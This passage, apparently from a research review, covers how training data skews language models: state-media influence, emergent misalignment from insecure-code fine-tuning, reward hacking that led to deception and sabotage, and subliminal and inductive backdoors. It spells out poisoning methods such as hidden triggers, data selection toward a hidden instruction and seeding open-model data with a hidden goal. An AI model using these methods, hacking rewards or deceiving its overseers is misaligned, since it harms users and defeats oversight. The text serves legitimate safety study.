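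This is a correlation, and the countries at each end differ in many ways besides press freedom. The lowest category contains India, Vietnam, Turkey, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan, and the highest contains four Nordic countries, Estonia and Lithuania. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, which rules out the explanation that models are simply kinder to every government in some languages. However, the models favoured China somewhat in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

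### English is not a neutral baseline

All of these comparisons measure one language against another. Suppose that b is the slant of a model's answers in a given language, measured against some neutral standard and positive when it favours the government. The researchers observe only the sign, and roughly the size, of

b(Chinese) − b(English).

This difference would be positive if the Chinese answers were slanted and the English ones neutral, but also if the Chinese answers were neutral and the English ones hostile. English-language media are influenced by their own governments, owners and readers, and nobody has shown that their average view of China is correct.

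A model can seem favourable to Beijing or critical of it, depending on what it is compared with. GPT-4o seems favourable when its Chinese answers are compared with its English ones. It seems critical when compared with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, which gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the questions. Neither comparison can establish what a fair answer would be.

The 37-country study reduces this problem, because English answers that were equally harsh about every government could not produce a correlation with press freedom. But English-language media probably criticise autocracies more than democracies, often with good reason, so English answers may be harsher about Turkmenistan than about Denmark. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The results held, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the reference.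 The Chinese check is more useful, since Spanish-language media may share many of the English-language media's views. It suggests that harshness in the English answers is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Changing the baseline doesn't reveal which documents cause the differences that remain. Even without government influence, Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China than English speakers do. Developers may also fine-tune their models more thoroughly in English. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that media control best fits all six. They make a good case that media control has some effect, but it is unknown how much of the gap in commercial models it explains.

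### A Ukrainian model that leans towards Russia

A question in a country's language does not necessarily bring out its government's views. Kamińska and Klynina asked four Gemma-based models about the war in Ukraine, having each divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian government's. When they asked in Russian for a careful analysis, Lapa, a model adapted for Ukrainian users, gave the factual position an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% for the unadapted Gemma model and 78% for Saiga, the model for Russian users.

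MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute built for Ukraine, gave 77.5%, so the two models made for Ukraine were at opposite ends of the range. A Ukrainian ministry that chose Lapa for its orientation to analyse Russian-language material would have picked the weakest of the four models.

Lapa had the relevant facts. Its answer on the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, like Saiga's, listed the country's democratic record and the poor election results of its far right. But Saiga's answer labelled the Russian arguments propaganda and gave the factual position 95%, while Lapa's treated them as legitimate historical arguments and gave it 30%. The wording of the request also affected the results. Asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, the unadapted Gemma model gave the factual position 35% when the prompt called for a structured analysis and 75% when it was conversational.

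Kamińska and Klynina presume that Lapa's developers fine-tuned it mainly on Ukrainian literary, cultural and everyday text, and that Saiga's training included Russian-language journalism and scholarship that argues against these narratives. They did not inspect either dataset. If they are right, their result is compatible with the findings on China. Many Russian speakers live outside Russia, so the Kremlin controls less of what exists in Russian than Turkmenistan's government does in Turkmen, which is why Russian was not among the 37 languages.

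### Bias by removal

Censorship biases training data without adding anything to it. In the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, a censor can leave ε, the planted share, at zero and change P, the text that a developer would have collected anyway. If k(x) is the probability that document x survives censorship, the developer collects from

P′(x) = k(x)P(x) / Σ k(y)P(y),

where the sum covers every document that people would otherwise have published.

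Suppose that, without censorship, news outlets would have published 100 articles about a leader, 60 favourable and 40 critical. If censors delete 30 of the critical ones, the favourable share rises from 60% to 86%. A propagandist would have to write 180 more favourable articles to reach the same share without deleting any.

None of the 70 surviving articles was planted, and every one could be sincere and accurate, so an investigator could not detect the censorship by reading them alone. The investigator would have to compare them with other texts, such as copies saved before the deletions or writing from places the censors cannot reach. Saved copies would still not include criticism that people were too frightened to write.

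None of the six studies isolates this effect. Waight and colleagues measured text that the state scripted or curated, and acknowledge that they captured almost none of the indirect effects of media control. Censorship may help explain why even ordinary Chinese web pages made Llama 2 more favourable to the government, though sincere patriotism would have the same effect.

Removing data can also introduce bias that nobody intended. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* divides state media into outlets under government control and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English web crawls, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when independent publishers blocked web crawlers, presumably to protect their work. Their page counts fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed far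 less.

The 93% figure partly reflects a change of labels. It uses 2025 classifications for every year, and in 2025 the agency that runs Voice of America was reclassified from independent to controlled. With the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media made up only about 0.2% of English pages by 2025, so the rise may have little effect on a model's English answers outside the subjects these outlets cover heavily.

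### Poisoning without a poisoner

Waight and colleagues describe the influence of state media control on models as similar to data poisoning, except that it "does not necessarily require intent". They believe that the influence so far has been unintentional, and know of no evidence that governments were trying to affect models. The Chinese case isn't poisoning because the government was writing to influence people rather than models. It wrote scripts and directed newspapers to print them, and readers of a commercial paper couldn't easily tell who had written an article. The text still reached a public training set and very probably commercial ones, and in an experiment it changed a model's answers.

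The dates support this reading. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022. An official who wrote a script in 2014 is very unlikely to have had chatbots in mind.

Dates will be less helpful for articles that newspapers print now. Waight and colleagues expect governments to try to influence models in future, if they aren't doing so already. China's Publicity Department, the party body behind many of the scripts, could come to value their effect on models and keep sending the same kind of scripts to the same newspapers. Scripts issued for that purpose would be poison, even if they read like the earlier ones. A change in the government's habits, such as a sudden effort to place scripts on sites that crawlers visit but people don't, might reveal the purpose.

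## Emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

The scripted articles that shifted Llama 2's answers about China praised the Chinese government, so anyone who read them could have guessed which way the model would move. Readers of the training data have no such clue with emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow task. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues announced the effect in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code.

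### The insecure-code experiment

The training set contained about 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with a simple Python programming task, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the experiment, describes the users as novices who might have used the code.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples and then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it was harmless and well-meaning) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Most answers were still normal, but some called for AIs to enslave humans, and others gave advice that could have killed the person asking.

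The well-known figure of 20% for GPT-4o's misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved in general. According to Evans, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o.

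Unlike a model trained to accept harmful requests, the insecure-code model still refused most of them, but it gave harmful answers to harmless requests. A loss of safeguards alone therefore doesn't explain its behavior. The effect also appeared in pretrained models that had never been trained as assistants, so it doesn't depend on assistant training.

### A teacher's request and a trigger

In one variant, the researchers kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure programming. The misalignment almost disappeared. It was also absent when the researchers kept the original requests and had the assistant supply secure code. Neither the insecure code nor training on programming tasks was therefore enough to produce the effect. It depended on examples in which the assistant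 gave users insecure code they hadn't asked for.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later tested the teaching variant more thoroughly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same dataset and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added a note about preparing materials for a class to each question, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. At least for GPT-4.1, the teacher's request confined the misalignment to a particular setting but did not entirely prevent it.

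In another variant, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger. The fine-tuned model misbehaved broadly on questions unrelated to code, but only when the trigger was present. Unlike the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, this backdoor produced behaviour that the training examples did not contain.

### Why a narrow lesson has broad effects

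A simple comparison helps to explain these results. Let B be a broad change that makes the model malicious everywhere, and N a narrow change that makes it malicious only in the situations where the training data shows bad behaviour. If one treats fine-tuning as a choice between these two explanations of the data D, then

P(B | D) / P(N | D) = [P(B) / P(N)] × [P(D | B) / P(D | N)].

The first fraction on the right compares how readily training produces each change, and the second compares how well each change fits the data. Every example in the original dataset is insecure code, which both changes predict about equally well, so the second fraction is close to 1. The data doesn't train the model to behave well elsewhere, and Evans gives much the same explanation in words.

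In the trigger variant, the examples without the trigger contain good code, which a model that was malicious everywhere would be less likely to write. If such a model were half as likely to write each example as a model with only the narrow change, ten examples would reduce the odds of broad malice relative to the narrow change by a factor of about a thousand. The odds then favour the narrow change, and the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Fine-tuning doesn't literally compute these odds, but comparing them predicts which variants should stay narrow.

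When the training data favours neither a broad change in the model nor a narrow one, the data alone can't explain why training produces the broad one. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that training reaches the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one, judged by efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise that result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and describe their own search for a narrow solution, in which they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. No schedule produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and was much less misaligned in general.

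In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable themes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and every dataset produced broad misalignment. A model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

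Wang and colleagues then checked which of about 2.1 million features had become more active after the training. They strengthened each of the 1,000 most promising features in the original GPT-4o and found ten that had a strong effect on misalignment. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

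On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including villains. Villains are more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate villains in other ways too. Some evidence for this comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. After OpenAI's researchers rewarded one for writing insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

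The account implies that the characters come from ordinary text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated such features in four open models. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and much sarcastic opinion writing. The documents came from a public collection similar to what the models probably trained on, so the search shows what kind of text activates the features but not which documents created them.

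Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. Human-written text, tidied up and paired with suitable questions, produced few coherent misaligned answers and a lot of confusion. When another model used the same documents to write new questions and answers, up to 10.4% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. The same procedure applied to random documents gave 4.0% for that model. Both the villainous content and its form therefore mattered. Perhaps fine-tuning mainly attaches an existing bad character to the assistant's role rather than creating one, and an example of an assistant behaving like a villain does this more directly than a story about a villain.

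These explanations fit together fairly well. The persona account describes what changes inside the model, and the ease of the broad solution explains why the change isn't confined to code. Separately fine-tuned models also seem to share some internal components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) identifies three locations where the same attention heads, which carry information between tokens, are involved in several of these models. But researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, say this has prevented anyone from testing the competing explanations against each other.

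### How far the effect varies

Many models hardly show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. Only two were significantly more misaligned both times, and three more were in just one of the two runs. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were among the largest, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

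Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, they measured the change as

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now misbehaves every time. A model that went from 10% to 55% would score 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, while the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.306.

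The two findings are less contradictory than they look. The largest model in the second study had 70 billion parameters, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects in models above 200 billion. Most of the second study's datasets also contained something other than code, and bad advice generally has a stronger effect than bad code. Reckless medical advice made all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models significantly more misaligned. The two newest models in the second study were the least affected, which is encouraging but may be a result of the fine-tuning method. It altered a smaller part of Qwen3.8-27B than of the other models because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design.

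The choice of questions matters as much here as in the audits of Kremlin claims. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, yet they had become noticeably more discriminatory. Across all the datasets, deception was most often the behaviour that changed most, and the standard questions captured it poorly.

The measured misalignment rate also depends on how the answers are judged. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, scored one set of answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-off rules, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. It also reports rates of around 5% after fine-tuning on data that was merely odd, such as unpopular tastes in art, so a small effect from insecure code may have little to do with the code being insecure.

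The effect is real despite these caveats, since control models trained on good answers to the same questions rarely become misaligned. But a figure such as 20% describes one model, one set of questions and one judge, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the risk of fine-tuning on bad code.

### Cheating on training tasks

Researchers built every dataset described so far to see what would happen, either writing the bad answers themselves or having a model write them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more natural route to emergent misalignment: reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a training task without doing what the task was meant to teach. For instance, a model asked to write a program might tamper with the test that checks it.

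According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive and sabotage. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* adds that nobody had trained or instructed it to do those things.

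The model produced its own attempts and a flawed scoring system rewarded the dishonest ones, so nobody supplied harmful examples here either. But the researchers told the model about the cheats, so the experiment doesn't establish how often this happens when a model has to discover them itself. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a milder effect. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test, though it deceived people and undermined oversight more often than before.

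In such a case, there is no outside author whose intentions one could investigate. The developer chose the tasks and the scoring but wanted honest solutions. If such a model were found in use, an investigator who assumed that broad hostility must come from hostile data would wrongly look for a saboteur.

### How easily the behaviour goes away

Emergent misalignment can look easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all the misalignment. A similar amount of good health advice worked almost as well.

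Schreiber and Goldstein report that stopping fine-tuning earlier can often prevent emergent misalignment. In their experiments, models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before they became significantly more misaligned than the controls. Early stopping worked less well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared early. The coding result also seems to conflict with Evans's account, in which the gap between the insecure and secure models opens very early and then widens gradually. Both could be right if the early gap was too small for Schreiber and Goldstein's test to detect. In that case, stopping early would leave a model less misaligned, but it might still be affected.

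In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to repair the model, and a second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

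More troublingly, a remedy may hide the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The researchers then instructed the model to format its answers as Python text, which made the questions resemble the training data. With that instruction, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture.

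The comparison between broad and narrow changes predicts this. Training on helpful conversations discourages a model from being malicious everywhere, but not from being malicious only around code. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish. The model then behaved well unless a question mentioned the sea. Asked about boredom on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for a road trip.

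These results also explain an apparent conflict over how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues, who mixed insecure code with secure code, saw mild misalignment only once about 75% of the examples were insecure. Dubiński and colleagues found some when only 5% of the examples were insecure code, but the other 95% were conversation, so all of the code in their mixture was insecure. Misalignment probably depended on the share of bad examples within a given context, as the effect of planted text in pretraining did.

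Later training has a similar weakness. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to 0.1% of the standard questions but 0.41% of those in the coding format. Even the higher rate is low, and the remedy worked for most purposes, but a clean result on standard questions cannot rule out misbehaviour in settings that resemble the bad data.

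### One dataset, several histories

Suppose a ministry pays a contractor to fine-tune a coding assistant, and the assistant begins to give officials hostile advice. Investigators find that the training examples are full of insecure code. The contractor may have copied them from old projects that nobody had reviewed. A foreign intelligence service may have altered them to make the ministry's software easy to break into. Or the service may have read the research on emergent misalignment and altered them to produce the hostile advice.

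If the files are identical in all three cases, the ministry might get the same range of models in each. Emergent misalignment also means that a model can behave in ways its training data doesn't describe. No document here recommends harming anyone, and the model can acquire the disposition even if nobody wrote it down or thought of it.

A single dataset can therefore be deliberately poisoned to produce one behaviour and also produce another by accident, so one has to ask separately about each behaviour whether somebody implanted the disposition behind it. If the intelligence service wanted only weak code, then the insecure code is deliberate and the hostile advice is a side effect. That side effect would be unwelcome, because an assistant that praises dictators is likely to draw attention to its other flaws.

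The training data may still contain clues about intent. A contractor's careless work would probably include some good code, so a dataset in which all 6,000 examples are flawed would suggest intent, or at least a single faulty source. Bad health advice is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues found that mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, and a careless company could plausibly collect a dataset that bad. They list poor data quality and deliberate poisoning as separate ways the effect could arise in practice, and note that wrong but innocent-looking data might get past safeguards meant to catch malicious data.

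Backdoors rely on hidden triggers, but a trigger could also arise by accident, which makes it weaker evidence of an attacker. The researchers built the fish recipes on purpose, but a careless developer could combine bad examples on one subject with good ones on everything else, and the model would then misbehave only when that subject came up. The kind of trigger is better evidence of intent than the fact that one exists. A condition such as "anything about fishing" may just reflect where the bad data was, unlike a meaningless string of characters.

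### The purpose a text expresses

Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching variant was harmless because a reader can explain the assistant's conduct without assuming it means harm. An assistant that gives vulnerable code to a teacher is being helpful, while one that gives the same code to a novice without disclosing the vulnerability appears malicious or incompetent.

The researchers made both datasets for the same experiment, so their own purpose can't explain why the resulting models differed. The difference must come from the purpose a reader would attribute to the assistant from the text. The model need not judge motives for this to happen. Helpful replies to a teacher are close to what it would have produced anyway, so training on them should do little to strengthen a different character.

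Inoculation prompting relies on the same idea. Developers who have to train on bad examples add an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues put the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every insecure-code example. Earlier work had found that this makes the finished model less misaligned on standard questions, because the instruction accounts for the code and the model's usual character can stay the same. Anthropic used the method in its work on cheating, where telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable substantially reduced the broader misbehaviour. Strict instructions not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's headline. A model that cheats despite such instructions is also learning to disobey.

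Inoculation has the same weakness as the other remedies. When Dubiński and colleagues told their inoculated GPT-4.1 that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave misaligned answers again. The same instruction had no such effect on the original model. The stated purpose influences what the model learns but does not fully control it.

It is less clear why models so often generalize from wrong answers as if those answers were malicious. The original dataset is equally consistent with an assistant that is bad at programming, and Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with wrong answers to mathematics problems, which show little sign of ill will. One possible reason is that these models are already good at such tasks, and an error from a capable assistant looks more deliberate than the same error from a beginner. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some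 support for this, finding that misalignment spread further from tasks a model had learned well than from tasks that were hard for it. That experiment used artificial data, however, and the explanation remains a guess.

Real authors can have this effect without meaning any harm. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues took chemistry questions from a public website and trained models on either the most popular or the least popular answer to each. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, but the unpopular answers caused more. The misalignment from the popular answers suggests that part of the effect came simply from training on forum posts. The people who wrote the unpopular answers were presumably mistaken, rude or in a hurry, and it is very unlikely that they were trying to corrupt a language model.

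An attacker who wanted a model to misbehave only in classrooms could exploit the same gap in reverse, by presenting the bad examples as teaching material. Each example would appear to a reviewer to have a respectable purpose, and GPT-4.1's results suggest that the standard questions would reveal almost nothing. A reviewer can learn what purpose a dataset expresses by reading it, which helps to predict what a model will learn from it, but the ministry would still need the contractor's emails to find out what its author wanted.

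## Training data that carries a disposition without showing it

A reviewer can see that the code in the insecure-code dataset is insecure. Other datasets change a model just as broadly, but a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single example. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's preferences from text unrelated to them. In weird generalisation, a model trained on narrow, harmless-looking facts changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

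### Learning to love owls from numbers

Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported subliminal learning in July 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. Their basic experiment used two copies of the same model, a "teacher" and a "student". The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that said it loved owls. They asked it to continue lists of arbitrary numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. Then they fine-tuned the student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it to name its favourite animal.

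The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Misalignment spread the same way. One student proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering, and the article's title is a student's advice to a user who was fed up with their husband. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

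### Why the models need a shared starting point

The love of owls passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Owls*. The numbers therefore don't encode the preference in a way that any model could pick up. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

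A simplified version takes a few lines. Let both models start with parameters θ, and let the teacher's trait be a small change δ, so that the teacher has parameters θ + δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

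ηJᵀJδ,

and the overlap between this change and the trait is

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever the trait affects the outputs at all. This holds whether the input is a list of numbers or a recipe. If the student starts from different parameters, the outputs differ for many reasons besides δ, and the argument fails.

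The theorem covers one small training step and guarantees only its direction. It doesn't establish whether thousands of steps on filtered text will move the student far enough to name owls. Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar one. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. For some animals, this direction is weak. When adding it directly to the original model never produced the preference, as with raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, students didn't learn the preference from numbers either.

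### Replications and failures

Many groups have reproduced the effect, but it does not appear reliably. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" limits how many independent directions the change can take. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the parameters.

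The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 12.9% when tested without it. The baseline was 8.9%.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, the size of the training steps, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times was a poor substitute for new examples.

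The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier to produce. The same dataset can barely affect one developer's model and strongly affect another's. An investigator who trains a test model on a suspect dataset and sees no change has cleared it only for that model and those settings.

Most of these experiments transfer a harmless preference for an animal, but Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits. They fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's, so it had partly acquired a backdoor from data that contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes,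 compared with 10.9% for the original model.

In both experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the text. Someone who can only publish text has a harder task. A version of the French backdoor did transfer through text alone, but it took 4.5 million number sequences from a teacher that the researchers had steered.

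### Passing on a disposition by accident

Developers routinely train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation, because it passes on skills efficiently. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether it also passes on dispositions. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when pursuing a goal and another to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, which had nothing to do with safety, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers.

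Smaller models were trained on answers from either a harm-accepting or a harm-avoiding teacher model, then given management decisions in which the profitable option might hurt someone. IBM's Granite model avoided the harm 28% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 52% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 31% and 59%. Granite comes from a different model family than the teachers, so a disposition can evidently sometimes transfer without a shared starting point. But when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, Granite's results hardly differed between the two.

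Divergence tokens carry part of the signal. These occur where the two teachers, given the same text so far, would choose different next tokens. They made up about 2% of the answers and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "outcome". Excluding them from training shrank Granite's gap from 23 percentage points to under 10. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect.

Tang and Yen gave their teachers opposite dispositions on purpose. A developer who chooses a teacher for its test scores gets whatever disposition comes with it, probably a weaker one, and may never find out. In some forms of distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them, so the developer has no text from the teacher to inspect. Granite's harm avoidance still differed under this method (33% against 43%), and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found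 that broad misalignment can also spread this way.

Political attitudes can also pass through filters. Feng and colleagues used data from an earlier study in which the teacher model favoured the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan while answering ordinary instructions. Filters removed every answer that mentioned the favoured subject, using a judge model that was given the subject and instructed to flag even subtle signs of it. Student models acquired the preference anyway. Later research found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and models could often recognise these traces by reading. Some data that passes a filter therefore still contains detectable signs of a preference, which may explain why this kind of preference can transfer between different models.

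### Harmless facts that add up

Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues described weird generalisation in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). In one experiment they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a love of Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and none identified him by itself, but the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

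Suppose each of the 90 facts is only 1.2 times as probable for Hitler as for some other person, and that the facts are independent. One fact is very weak evidence that the person is Hitler, but all 90 together favour Hitler by a factor of 1.2⁹⁰, or about 13 million. A filter that judges examples one at a time misses this combined evidence, but training can pick it up because it adjusts one set of parameters to fit all the examples.

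The same researchers introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reproduced a different inductive backdoor in the open model Qwen3-8B. Asked to name the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated May 2027, the model favoured Israel's Mossad, although its training task was unrelated to the question.

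Commercial data could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. When they tested the models on 500 prompts about subjects from criminal justice to technology habits, the slant had spread far beyond economics. It also spread from questions about music, where one "right-wing" answer was a preference for country, and from imitations of the finance and human resources material that a real company might use. One model responded to very benign prompts with extreme statements 28% of the time. The researchers chose answers with a consistent slant, and don't know why it spreads. Still, a firm whose staff share an outlook could easily assemble 200 such answers about payroll without noticing the slant.

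### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose the ministry's contractor delivers thousands of correct answers to science questions, and the reviewers approve every one. Their approval is good evidence against crude poisoning, such as false claims or nonsense triggers, but it barely changes the odds of a subliminal attack, because the answers would look fine whether or not someone had chosen the teacher model for its disposition.

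An attacker needn't write anything at all. Feng and colleagues tested logit-linear selection, a method that takes an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and keeps the pairs that best fit a hidden instruction. For a prompt p, preferred response r⁺, rejected response r⁻ and hidden instruction s, the score is

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)],

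where π is the probability the model gives to a response. The score is high if the instruction makes the model lean further towards the preferred response. With the instruction "You really love owls", training on the highest-scoring pairs taught a model to bring up owls. Ordinary people may have written every response in good faith. The plan is entirely in the choice of which ones to keep, and it would survive only in the selection code or in its author's notes.

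A slant in a model doesn't prove that anyone put it there deliberately. If a commercial model has picked up a government's phrasing from scripted news, and another developer trains a model on its answers, the second model could inherit some of the slant even though neither the scriptwriters nor either developer meant to influence it. Nobody has traced such a sequence in a real product, but each step has some experimental support.

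Oskar Hollinsworth of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that he thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. He also described a possible attack in which someone gives an open model a hidden goal, uses it to generate data that others find useful, and publishes the data for anyone who fine-tunes the same model. The attack is plausible because an open model's starting point is public. Planting a disposition in web text for pretraining would be much harder, since these experiments all involve fine-tuning on concentrated data from one source.

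Subliminal learning also qualifies the earlier argument that a finished model adds no evidence about intent once an investigator knows the training data. That argument depends on the investigator being able to work out everything the data would teach. Nobody can do that by reading lists of numbers, so a trained model may reveal a pattern that was in the data, though not why it was there.

### Recovering a hidden trait from the data

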